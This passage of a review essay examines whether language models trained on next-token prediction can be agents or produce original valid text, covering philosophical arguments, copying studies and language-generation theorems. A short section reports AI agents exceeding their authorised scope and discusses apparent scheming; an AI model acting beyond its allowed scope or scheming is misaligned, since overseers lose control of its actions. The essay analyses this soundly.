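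Perrier and Bennett reply that stored memory is just more text for the model to read, and that the model's next output may contradict it. This happened in the drift experiments, but how often it happens differs between systems. Perrier and Bennett call the effect of features like stored memory largely an empirical question and recommend measuring it before and after deployment. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that goal-directedness scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They propose watching how agents behave over time in realistic simulations and looking for properties such as persistence, which is close to what the better tests already do.

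### When an agent exceeds its instructions

METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had pursued an objective beyond their authorised scope in July. One such case can refute the claim that agents built on language models never work towards an outcome that nobody authorised, if pursuit of that outcome explains their actions better than a series of accidents does. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people investigate and publicise the striking cases. It is also weak evidence about base models, because the agents combined post-trained models with tools.

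A single case also does not establish where the objective came from. An agent may break a rule because it is pursuing its assigned task by any available means, or because training has given it an aim of its own. The same actions can fit both explanations. To tell which is right, researchers would have to rerun the agents with a different task, or with the same task but nothing to gain from exceeding the scope, and see whether the behaviour changed.

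## Do philosophical arguments against machine agency depend on next-token prediction?

Some philosophers think that no experiment on behaviour could show that a language model is an agent, because agency requires something that behaviour doesn't reveal. They often mention how these models work, but few of their arguments depend on next-token prediction. Most would apply equally to a program that wrote whole paragraphs at once, or one that learned chess by playing against itself. These philosophers also use "agency" in different senses, from moral responsibility to the self-maintenance of living things. A system could lack agency in all these senses and still pursue goals in the modest sense that the experiments measure.

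### Sampling and choice

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the argument most closely tied to how language models generate text. It concerns systems that learn by next-token prediction and produce output by sampling, and it concludes that they can't be morally responsible for what they write:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
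3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't regard their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet illustrates the requirement about thoughts with a thermometer. Its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard. Keshet thinks a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading.

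Sampling plays a small part in these arguments. Keshet correctly points out that random variation in a model's answers isn't choice, but the conclusion would be the same for a model that always picked the most probable token. Randomness in the last step also doesn't rule out an earlier choice. For example, a manager who draws lots among three shortlisted candidates has still chosen the shortlist.

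Keshet's account of training is the weakest part of the argument. Keshet writes that developers use sampling only after training, so a model learns without generating text of its own or correcting itself. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model has sampled. Keshet extends the argument to reasoning models but discusses only techniques for using a finished model, such as asking for intermediate steps or taking the most common of several answers, and leaves out that developers also train these models on reasoning the models have sampled.

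Keshet could accept this correction and reply that a reward from outside still doesn't make a model's states mean anything to the model. But that reply doesn't depend on next-token prediction. Keshet also relies on the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, an argument that applies to every computer program. Harnad asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could have any meaning of their own, a problem for any system that works only with symbols.

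Keshet accepts that an agent whose behaviour has ordinary causes could be responsible if it responded to reasons and regarded its actions as its own. He denies that language models respond to reasons, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This inference is close to what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. Learned correlations might be how a system responds to reasons, as neurons are in people. To rule this out, Keshet would need evidence that a model's behaviour doesn't change in the right way when the reasons do.

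### Commitment and role play

The claim that language models don't commit themselves has better support. Keshet describes a model that in one context produces the statement that people ought to keep their promises, in another produces a justification for breaking them, and has no capacity to reconcile the two.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a sharper example in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A chatbot playing twenty questions may claim to have an object in mind without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. They suggest describing the chatbot as playing a character, and treating talk of its beliefs and aims as talk about that character. This allows people to describe its behaviour in psychological terms without taking it for a person. They stress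 that a system playing a character bent on survival could still do serious harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

The twenty-questions example depends on what the system stores. If the chatbot first wrote "teapot" in private notes that stayed in its context, it could give the same answer every time. Keshet would presumably deny that this is commitment, because the chatbot might not regard the note as its own. But such a note may be enough to keep an agent working towards the same outcome over many steps.

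### Does the training task tell us what kind of mind a system has?

Keshet also argues that a model's competence comes from recognising patterns rather than grasping meaning, because the training objective captures statistical regularities and not truth. Scott Alexander gives a reason to doubt this kind of inference in an essay on Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander distinguishes several levels at which one can describe a mind. Evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, much as companies shape language models for profit. Evolution also gave people ways of learning. According to a theory called predictive coding, the most powerful of these is to predict what the senses will register next and adjust the brain when the prediction is wrong. Language models learn by a corresponding method, next-token prediction. The procedures that learning produces are at a lower level. Someone doing a sum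 carries the one without thinking about reproduction or what her teacher will say next, although both helped shape her brain. Alexander concludes that "next-token predictor" describes the task that shaped a language model but not how the model thinks.

One of his examples is a study by Anthropic of how Claude decides where to break a line of text. A line break is a token, so deciding where to put one is next-token prediction. Nobody could have deduced from the training task the method that the researchers found. Claude represents quantities such as the running character count as positions on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix.

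*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a similar case. Researchers trained a model to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or describing the board. The model learned to keep track of the board anyway. A probe could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board.

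Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether a language model has beliefs and desires into two parts. The first is whether it has internal states that represent the world. They argue that language models meet five conditions taken from existing theories, including that such states carry information, affect behaviour and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. The second is whether a model has stable dispositions to act, so that its output is best explained as promoting some goal. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Their case rests mainly on theories that explain representation in physical terms, so it may not persuade a philosopher who thinks meaning requires conscious experience.

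Alexander's comparison with brains is open to two objections. He calls the analogy between the two kinds of prediction close but not exact, and predictive coding is still a theory. If that theory is wrong, the brain is a poor example of a mind trained by prediction. But another of his examples doesn't depend on the theory. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy makes that decision with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the process that shapes a system doesn't determine what the system does.

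In the Astral Codex Ten comments, one reader also objected that the comparison doesn't address a person's motives for saying something, and that people evaluate what they are about to say before they say it. A reasoning model can check a draft in its notes before answering, so evaluation doesn't clearly separate people from models. The objection about motives is harder to answer, because evolution gave people hunger and fear as well as an ability to learn, and next-token prediction has no obvious equivalent. The training task can also limit what a model learns, as it did in the path-star mazes. Alexander's argument therefore shows that the label "next-token predictor" isn't enough to rule out thinking, but it doesn't establish that language models think. Another reader defended the essay by pointing out that it claims no more than this.

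### Speech that nothing in the situation causes

The worry about motives goes back to René Descartes, who thought that a machine might utter words when touched but could never reply sensibly to everything people said. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a manuscript under peer review, adapts his argument to language models, drawing heavily on the linguist Noam Chomsky. It separates productivity, the ability to form endless new sentences, from creativity, the ability to use them in ways that suit a situation but are not caused by it.

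1. Behaviour is creative only if it suits the situation and no identifiable stimulus controls it.
2. Ordinary human speech meets this standard.
3. A language model produces output whenever it gets an input and otherwise produces nothing, so an identifiable stimulus controls its behaviour.
4. Therefore, language models are productive but not creative.

The case for human creativity comes from Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as a response to stimuli. Chomsky objected that we can identify the supposed stimulus only after we hear the response. For example, someone who sees rain may mention her garden, complain about the bus or say nothing, and an observer can find a suitable cause for each, but only afterwards.

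This argument doesn't depend on tokens or on how a model learned. It applies to any program that runs when it gets an input, and the manuscript extends it to agent systems. One of its examples is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had more than 120,000 posts within days. People had registered the agents and directed them to post on particular subjects, and a timer prompted them to keep taking part, although the agents seemed to be talking among themselves and even founded a religion.

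The argument applies different standards to people and to models. It requires only that a prompt reliably lead to some output from a model, but it requires a stimulus to account for the particular words a person says. People are often predictable by the easier standard too, since most will reply to a greeting. A prompt alone doesn't meet the harder standard, because predicting a model's particular words also requires its weights and any random numbers used in sampling. Complete knowledge of a person's brain might similarly allow us to predict what she will say.

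*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* anticipates this reply and objects that nobody has shown that human speech has such causes, and that even a complete map of brain activity wouldn't explain why someone's words suit the situation. That may be true, but a complete list of a model's weights doesn't explain why its words suit the situation either. The manuscript also accepts that science may one day explain ordinary speech. The difference it identifies between people and machines could therefore be a difference in how much we know about each.

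Adults correct children until their speech suits the situation, and nobody concludes that the children's later remarks aren't their own. So even if a model's words suit the situation only because developers shaped them to meet human standards, as some claim, that alone doesn't show that the words aren't the model's own.

The manuscript treats apparent scheming by a model as a malfunction, on the grounds that the model couldn't have done otherwise. That classification makes little difference to someone who has to predict what an agent will do. If the supposed malfunction keeps leading to the same outcome when circumstances change, it is goal-directed by the working definition.

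### Uses that nobody can list in advance

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes a different argument, from theoretical biology. It starts from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. An engine block is meant for driving a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts.

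1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and there is no general way to deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only draw conclusions from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. Therefore, no algorithm can find a truly new use, and none can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues describe a program that plans by combining predefined objects and actions. They concede that it could work out that an engine block can crack open coconuts if it already knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they think people can go beyond any such list of facts. They compare the program to someone who can build a vast number of things from Lego bricks, but only by joining them as their makers intended. A person with sticky tape and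 a cutter can join and cut the bricks in ways that no list of parts would cover.

The assumption of fixed starting categories is much less plausible for a language model. Nobody gave it a list of the properties of engine blocks. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, but so is a writer's alphabet, and a writer can still describe a use that nobody has thought of. If every such description counts as already implicit in the tokens, then being limited to what is implicit rules out very little. Finding one new use also doesn't require listing all the others.

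Roli and colleagues argue that generalising from examples works only with features that someone has already identified. To conclude that all ravens are black, for example, one must already have the categories "raven" and "black". The Othello model is a counterexample to the simplest version of this claim. Its training data contained only the names of moves, but it learned to represent which squares were black, white or empty.

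A better version of the argument is that text records only the properties people have noticed and written down. Someone who handles an engine block may discover a property that appears in no text. This puts a model without tools at a disadvantage, but a model that receives results from experiments can also get information nobody has written down. Roli and colleagues extend their argument to robots, because a robot's sensors still feed an algorithm. But a human eye also turns light into a few fixed kinds of signal, so a fixed input format can't by itself prevent discovery.

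### Must an agent make itself?

Roli and colleagues also give a more basic reason why an algorithm can't find new uses for things, which is that it doesn't want anything, so no use matters to it. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) develops this into an argument about agency. A living cell makes its own enzymes and membranes, which maintain the conditions it needs to keep making them. Its basic goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal.

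1. An agent, in the biological sense, sets its own goals.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself can set its own goals.
3. Algorithms don't make themselves, since people supply their code, their hardware and their measure of success.
4. Therefore, algorithms are not agents.

This argument does not depend on how language models learn or generate text, and it applies equally to self-driving cars and chess programs. Jaeger accepts that an algorithm can have a purpose and some autonomy, but only on behalf of a person or an organisation. He also grants that computers can simulate self-producing processes, but he thinks such a simulation is extremely unlikely to have all the essential features of life. One reason is that computers keep software separate from hardware, whereas in a cell the molecules that read the genes are products of those genes.

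The claim that only self-making systems can set goals confuses where a goal comes from with whether a system pursues it. Breeders gave sheepdogs the urge to herd, yet sheepdogs pursue that goal persistently. Jaeger could reply that the dog is alive and also has goals of its own. But that would make being alive the test for agency, and it would follow almost by definition that software isn't an agent.

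This matters because Jaeger also concludes that we are extremely unlikely to see an autonomous AI system with aims contrary to ours running free outside its intended computing environment. That doesn't follow, because a system can pursue a goal that people gave it in ways they didn't intend. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated in 2026 were not alive, but they exceeded their authorised scope.

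Jaeger makes a more testable claim about ambiguity. In his view, organisms live in a "large world" where most problems are ill-defined, while an algorithm is confined to a "small world" where everything is already explicit, so it can't deal with ambiguous problems or double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, share many of his assumptions about life and mind, but they report that language models can explain jokes and translate with sensitivity to context. Jaeger may regard this as mimicry. If so, he is claiming that models do these things differently from organisms, and he can't also use that difference to predict that models will fail at them.

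Barandiaran and Almendros argue for a narrower conclusion:

1. An autonomous agent produces itself through its own activity, generates its own norms or goals, and starts and sustains its interaction with its surroundings.
2. A language model does neither of the first two things, and does the third only in part.
3. Therefore, a language model is not an autonomous agent.

They add that a model's activity doesn't even directly affect the model. This is largely true of a chatbot in use, but not of a model in reinforcement learning or of an agent system that rereads its own files. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* raises a similar objection to Roli and colleagues' claim that an AI system's actions don't arise from the history of its internal organisation, replying that a language model's weights and context are exactly such a history.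 This is a good answer if the history only has to be a kind of memory, but not if the system must produce its own organisation, because a separate training program adjusts the weights.

Whether a model starts and sustains its interactions depends mostly on how people deploy it. A chatbot waits for a prompt, while an agent system may go on acting for hours after a single instruction. The same model can run in either system, so the difference can't come from next-token prediction.

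Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks with a purposeful structure without having purposes itself. Unlike Jaeger, they don't infer that the systems pose little danger as agents. They warn that dismissive descriptions lead people to overlook what the systems can do. They also think a person working closely with a model may form intentions that neither would have produced alone, which makes the model more than a tool for carrying out the person's existing plans.

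### Language as something people do together

A related argument about language comes from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which treats the mind as an activity of living bodies. *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) objects to the assumption that a language is a complete thing that a large enough collection of text could capture.

1. Using language, as people do, is an activity of embodied participants who have something at stake.
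2. Language models have no bodies, don't take part in shared activities in this sense, and have nothing at stake.
3. Therefore, language models are not linguistic agents in the way that people are.

In a job interview, a candidate does more than produce words. She responds to the interviewer's tone and expression, follows the conventions of interviews, and tries to avoid awkwardness that could keep her from getting the job. Much of this never appears in a transcript. Birhane and McGann think the simplest real case of language looks more like playing with a baby who can't yet speak than like producing grammatical sentences without a body.

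Their objection is partly to learning from recorded text, so it would also apply to another method of learning from the same text. A robot would have a body of a sort, but on the enactive account a living body is constantly breaking down and has to act to keep going. A robot that only follows its program until the battery runs out doesn't depend on its own actions in this way.

The account describes human conversation persuasively, and it gives a good reason not to treat fluent text as proof that a model has mastered everything people do with language. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models can use language to pursue goals. Birhane and McGann compare language models to an Airbus, from which we can learn little about how hummingbirds fly. But an Airbus does fly, and a system with nothing at stake might similarly be able to negotiate a lower price by email.

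## Can a model produce valid text that was not in its training data?

Producing new text is easy, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary can write any string, including gibberish. The claim worth testing is that a model can't produce text that is both new and valid.

A model can produce valid text that was not in its training data. The models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained to write maze routes backwards solved nearly every test maze, although none of those mazes had appeared in their training data. Exact repetition is also unlikely in ordinary writing. A model with two acceptable choices at each of 100 points in an answer can write $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different answers, far more than any training text could contain. It is less obvious how much models copy in practice, and whether anything limits the range of valid text they can produce.

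### How much do models copy?

Researchers usually measure copying by checking whether each sequence of $n$ words or tokens in a model's output occurs in the training text. They compare the result with the same measurement of new human writing, because people also reuse phrases such as "at the end of the day".

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) compared text generated by GPT-2 and by three smaller models trained on Wikipedia articles with each model's training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) made a similar comparison for Pythia-12B, an open model with about 30 times as much training text as GPT-2. The table gives the share of generated sequences that did not occur in the training text.

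| Study | Length of sequence | Model's text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | 2 words | 2–3% | 6% |
| | 3 words | 17–22% | 31% |
| Merrill and colleagues, Pythia-12B | 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| | 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| | 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The models in the 2021 study kept to familiar word pairs, but their sequences of more than six words were new more often than those in human text. Pythia showed the opposite pattern. Of its ten-token sequences, 7% appeared in the training text, compared with 2% of those in human text.

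Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the larger model and training dataset. The sampling method probably matters too. McCoy and colleagues sampled from only the 40 most likely words at each step, while the Pythia figures come from sampling the whole vocabulary. When Merrill and colleagues restricted the sampling, Pythia's short sequences also became less novel than human ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the share of new ten-token sequences from 93% to 71%.

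The choice of human text also affects the comparison. A quarter of the documents held back from Pythia's training shared a passage of 50 tokens with the training text, which suggests that the collection contained many duplicates. Duplicates make human writing look less original than it is, so Merrill and colleagues used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the collection was complete. The 2021 study used held-back text, so it may have underestimated how novel people's longer sequences are.

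Both studies found some very long copies, mostly of text that occurs many times in the training data. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. Pythia wrote out part of a software licence that appears about 45,000 times in its training text. Larger Pythia models copied more than smaller ones.

More recent work shows that the amount of copying depends heavily on the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the outputs of three open models with the models' full training texts, the largest of which has about six trillion tokens. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the longest passage an output shared with the training text averaged 13 to 18 tokens, and at most three outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document,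 the average rose to between 25 and 32 tokens, and between 14 and 52 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more.

The models usually copied about as much or more with no prompt as when they were given the start of a training document. Most of the copied text was licences, code and templates. The Pythia figures in the table also come from unprompted text, so they may overstate the copying a user would see.

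*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) supports the same conclusion, using similarity of meaning instead of exact wording. Given 1,000 tokens of a human document to continue, the small open model SmolLM wrote text about as novel as human writing. Its successor, SmolLM2, wrote slightly less novel text, and text generated without a prompt was also less novel. Outsiders can't run exact checks like those of Barmina and colleagues on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data.

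### New words and new ideas

The sum 48,213 + 77,094 = 125,307 may never have appeared in print. A model that writes it produces a new, valid string, but nobody would call it a new idea. A paraphrase of a well-known fact can also consist entirely of new word sequences. Merrill and colleagues therefore suggest that novelty of wording sets an upper limit on novelty of meaning.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how well new wording predicts creativity. Twenty-six professional writers closely read passages from *New Yorker* stories and passages on the same subjects by two OLMo models, whose training data is public. The writers judged whether each expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and was original, and the researchers counted it as creative if it met all three conditions. The quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences were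 judged not creative about 91% of the time.

That figure covers both human and machine writing, so it mainly shows that unusual wording is weak evidence of creativity in either. Common word sequences can also seem creative, as in "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which one writer praised. But the more unusual an OLMo model's wording was, the less likely it was to make sense in context, while human writing showed no such pattern. In a small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that an expression was creative were about half those for human writing, but each model contributed only five passages and newer models have since replaced both.

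McCoy and colleagues found a similar conflict in 2021, when every change to the sampling settings that made text more novel also lowered its quality. The creativity researcher David Cropley argues that such a conflict limits how creative these models can be. But the 2021 study measured quality by how predictable the text was to another language model, and unusual text scores badly this way even when it is good.

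A useful test has to measure novelty and validity separately. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines them in a harmonic mean,

$$\frac{2\times\text{quality}\times\text{originality}}{\text{quality}+\text{originality}}.$$

When originality and quality are combined into one score, text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18, while text with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages and checks how much of the beginning of a string appears in large collections of text. If a correct answer soon differs from every sequence in the training data, copying a long passage can't explain it.

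### Generating from a language that nobody can identify

A separate line of work, begun by the computer scientist Mark Gold in 1967, concerns what any system could produce after learning only from examples. In Gold's game, a language is any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list and shows the learner its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each example, and succeeds if from some point on it always guesses right.

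Gold proved that this is often impossible. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) describe a simple family of languages that uses whole numbers in place of strings. One language is the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones. Each of the others contains all whole numbers from some starting point upwards.

Suppose the opponent shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "from 0 upwards", because that may be the right answer. Once it does, the opponent shows −1 and then continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards". The opponent then shows −2, and so on. If the learner ever stops revising its guess, the opponent can keep it wrong by continuing with the current language. Otherwise, the opponent eventually shows every whole number, and the learner never settles on the right answer.

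Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, gave the learner a different task. It no longer has to name the language, but must produce a new string from it. If $K$ is the true language and $S_t$ is the set of examples shown by step $t$, the output $a_t$ must satisfy

$$a_t\in K\setminus S_t$$

at every step from some point on. In the example above, the generator can simply name a number larger than any it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some method works for every countable collection of languages, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, even if the list never ends.

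For example, suppose each language is the set of multiples of some positive integer $k$, and the opponent has shown 8 and 24. Then $k$ could be 1, 2, 4 or 8. Every multiple of 8 belongs to all four languages, so the generator can output 16, a new and valid string, without knowing which language is the true one.

In general, the method goes through the list and keeps a candidate if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. At each step, it considers more of the list and generates from the last candidate it has kept. Suppose the true language is fifth on the list. If any of the first four candidates lacks a string from the true language, the opponent will eventually show that string and rule the candidate out. Any that remain contain the whole true language, so the method keeps the true language too. Every later candidate it keeps must then lie inside the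 true language, so everything it generates from that point on is valid. However, the method never detects that it has reached this point.

### The price in breadth

If the true language is the multiples of 2, then 6 is also a valid answer after 8 and 24. The generator can't safely offer it yet, because 6 would be wrong if $k$ were 4 or 8. In this family the loss is temporary, because the opponent must eventually show a number such as 10, which leaves only 1 and 2 as possible values of $k$ and makes 6 safe.

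In the family with starting points, the loss can be permanent. Suppose the generator must now give the whole set of strings it could produce, and this set must eventually match the unseen part of the true language exactly. The opponent can wait until the set contains nothing below 0, then show −1, wait until the set contains nothing below −1, then show −2, and so on. If the true language is all whole numbers, the generator keeps leaving out infinitely many valid answers. If it includes the lower numbers, it will be wrong whenever the language has a starting point.

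Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this kind of breadth is possible exactly when the language can be identified in Gold's sense. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings relaxes this condition only a little, and even the regular languages (those that finite-state machines can recognise) fail the weaker condition.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, reach a similar result when the examples are random samples. For most collections of languages, a large class of generators, including next-token predictors, must either give some invalid string a positive probability or miss some valid strings that were not in the examples. They summarise this as a model with breadth, meaning one that covers all the unseen valid strings, must hallucinate. The theorem doesn't establish how often, because an invalid string with a probability of one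 in a billion counts the same as one with a probability of one half. A model that samples from its full vocabulary has complete breadth in this sense because it can produce every string, valid or invalid.

Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears for every countable collection if the learner sees invalid strings as well as valid ones. For instance, a generator that receives −1 as an invalid example can infer that the language has a starting point and work out where it is. They suggest that feedback in post-training may help for the same reason. This is plausible, although real feedback is limited and sometimes wrong. The result also suggests that the limit comes from learning only from valid examples, not from writing one token at a time.

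### Covering half the language

A less demanding standard is to cover a fixed share of the language over the whole game. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, list the strings of the true language in order and define the lower density of the generator's output as

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{\text{number of the first }N\text{ strings that the generator ever produces}}{N}.$$

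Density is the share of the language that the generator is sure to cover, however far down the list of valid strings one looks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can have a density of zero because it keeps moving to smaller languages to avoid producing invalid strings. Kleinberg and Wei found another method that guarantees a density of at least one eighth. Their second paper, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), raised this to one half and proved that no method can guarantee more.

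The limit is one half because a generator gets no credit for a string that the opponent has already shown. If the language is the even numbers, the opponent can show 2, leave 4 to the generator, show 6, and so on. Even a generator that knew the language from the start would get only half of it. The result is compatible with the earlier impossibility theorems because density counts everything the generator produces over an endless game. After the opponent has shown −5, for instance, the generator can go back and produce −3 if the opponent hasn't shown it.

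Real training text never contains every valid sentence. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also consider an opponent who shows only a part of the language, whose lower density in the language is $\alpha$. The best guarantee is then $\alpha/2$, which *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) achieves with a simpler algorithm. If the language is the even numbers but the opponent shows only multiples of 4, a cautious generator will produce half of the multiples of 4, or a quarter of the even numbers. It will never produce 6, because the examples don't rule out that the language is just the multiples of 4 ($k=4$).

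### Allowing repeats and errors

Three papers from 2026 study the game under different rules. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) lets the generator repeat known strings in a fixed share of its outputs, which can be as small as one in a thousand. Under this rule, the generator can cover the whole language with a share of errors that falls to zero, provided the opponent eventually shows all of it. This confirms that the ban on repetition caused the limit of one half, but it doesn't make the generator more original, because the extra coverage comes from strings that the opponent has already shown.

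Strauss and colleagues also allow a generator that never repeats itself to make infinitely many errors, as long as their share of its output falls to zero. This can greatly increase coverage when the opponent shows little of the language. Suppose the opponent again shows only multiples of 4, and the generator gives safe answers except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it guesses the smallest number that neither player has used. It makes only 1,000 such guesses in a million steps, so they make at most 0.1% of its answers wrong. It eventually produces every even number that the opponent never shows, such as 6. Together with half of the multiples of 4, that is three quarters of the even numbers instead of one quarter.

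But the generator has no better reason to output 6 than 7. If the opponent shows only multiples of 4, neither the generator nor a user who relies on it alone can ever determine which of its guesses were correct.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, add a proof checker, which can reject invalid statements but can't distinguish valuable mathematics from trivia. Their example of trivia is an elaborate, computer-verified equation involving the golden ratio and the zeta function that amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. The generator has to find valuable statements after seeing only a share $\alpha$ of them, which represents the published literature. For a specially constructed family of languages, it can cover at most $\alpha/2$ of the valuable statements if it may produce only finitely many trivial ones. If it may produce infinitely many, the limit rises to $1-\alpha/2$, even if trivia make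 up a vanishing share of its output. If the literature contains 10% of the valuable statements, these limits are 5% and 95%. With the checker, the generator's unavoidable errors are trivia rather than falsehoods, but someone still has to pick out the valuable results.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) ask when errors are unavoidable even for a generator with no breadth requirement. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which that rate is the lowest a generator can achieve. These collections are all uncountable, so they include languages that no computer program can recognise, because there are only countably many programs. For countable collections, the original theorem still guarantees that the errors eventually stop.

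### What the theorems assume

In the original game, the true language is on a list of candidates, and the generator can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. Every string is either valid or invalid, and all the examples are valid. The generator can also remember every example, although *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies what happens when it can't. There is no limit on how many examples it may need before its errors stop. In practice, training text contains mistakes, nobody has a list of candidates for "all true and sensible English sentences", and developers stop training after a finite amount of text.

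The generator in these theorems can be any rule that turns examples into new strings. The proofs don't involve layers, attention or a training objective, and most don't use probabilities. The negative results therefore apply to any generator that learns under these conditions, including a person who never receives a correction. This means they can't show that next-token prediction is worse than another way of learning from the same examples.

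The positive results are equally general. They show that a system can learn only from valid examples and still do more than repeat them, but they don't show that a transformer trained on real text will find the method that works.

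## Does the training objective put a ceiling on originality?

In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Creative Behavior*, David Cropley argues that next-token prediction itself limits originality, and that a language model's creativity can't exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), where he works, he says such a model "will always produce something average".

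### A maximum of one quarter

Cropley starts from the standard definition of a creative product as one that is both effective and original. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes how he applies this to tokens. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective because it is likely to fit, but for the same reason it isn't novel. "Growling cloud" is novel but makes little sense. Cropley therefore sets novelty equal to one minus effectiveness, $E$, and multiplies the two to get creativity:

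$$C=E(1-E)=\tfrac14-\left(E-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

A square can't be negative, so $C$ is at most 0.25, which it reaches when $E$ is 0.5. Cropley then places 0.25 on a scale of human creativity, at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional expertise.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on a straight-line trade-off between effectiveness and novelty, which Dolan notes is a simplification. If novelty were $1-E^2$, the maximum would be 0.38, and if it were $1-E^{10}$, the maximum would be 0.72. Both maxima are still below one, but the comparison with amateurs depends on the maximum being 0.25.

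A token's probability is also a doubtful measure of its effectiveness. Suppose the candidates after "The cat is on the" are again "mat" at 50%, "sofa" at 30% and "roof" at 20%. The formula gives "roof" less than half the effectiveness of "mat", although a cat can just as well be on a roof. Probabilities must add up to one, so the more good continuations there are, the less probable each one is. If 100 words fitted equally well, each would have a probability of 0.01, and the formula would give them all a score that marks them as almost useless.

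The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the formula would limit human writing too. Cropley says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective. But if we used a language model to calculate the probability of each word in *Hamlet*, no word would score more than 0.25 by this formula. Human work can score higher only if judges rate its effectiveness and novelty separately, and they could rate a model's work the same way.

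### From a likely word to an unlikely work

Even if the formula were right about single tokens, it wouldn't limit a whole text. If a text has 1,000 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole is

$$0.9^{1000}\approx 10^{-46}.$$

Every word is predictable, but the model would almost never write the same text twice. The formula also fails if $E$ is the probability of the whole text, because then every text of this length scores almost zero, however good it is.

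The calculation shows that a work made of likely words can still be unlikely as a whole, although a tiny probability doesn't make a text original. A work's originality may depend on very few of its words. When Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, the word "ring" would have surprised a chemist, but most of the surrounding words might not have. If one token in the 1,000-token text had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the average probability per token would fall only from 0.9 to 0.899.

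Reader ratings are also evidence against inferring a work's value from its tokens. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic measures of short stories with human ratings of 11 qualities and found correlations close to zero for all 11. It attributes this to rigid, token-based methods that miss what readers value. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) recommends matching the measure to the task, using tokens or short sequences to assess originality of wording and whole paragraphs to assess originality of content or strategy.

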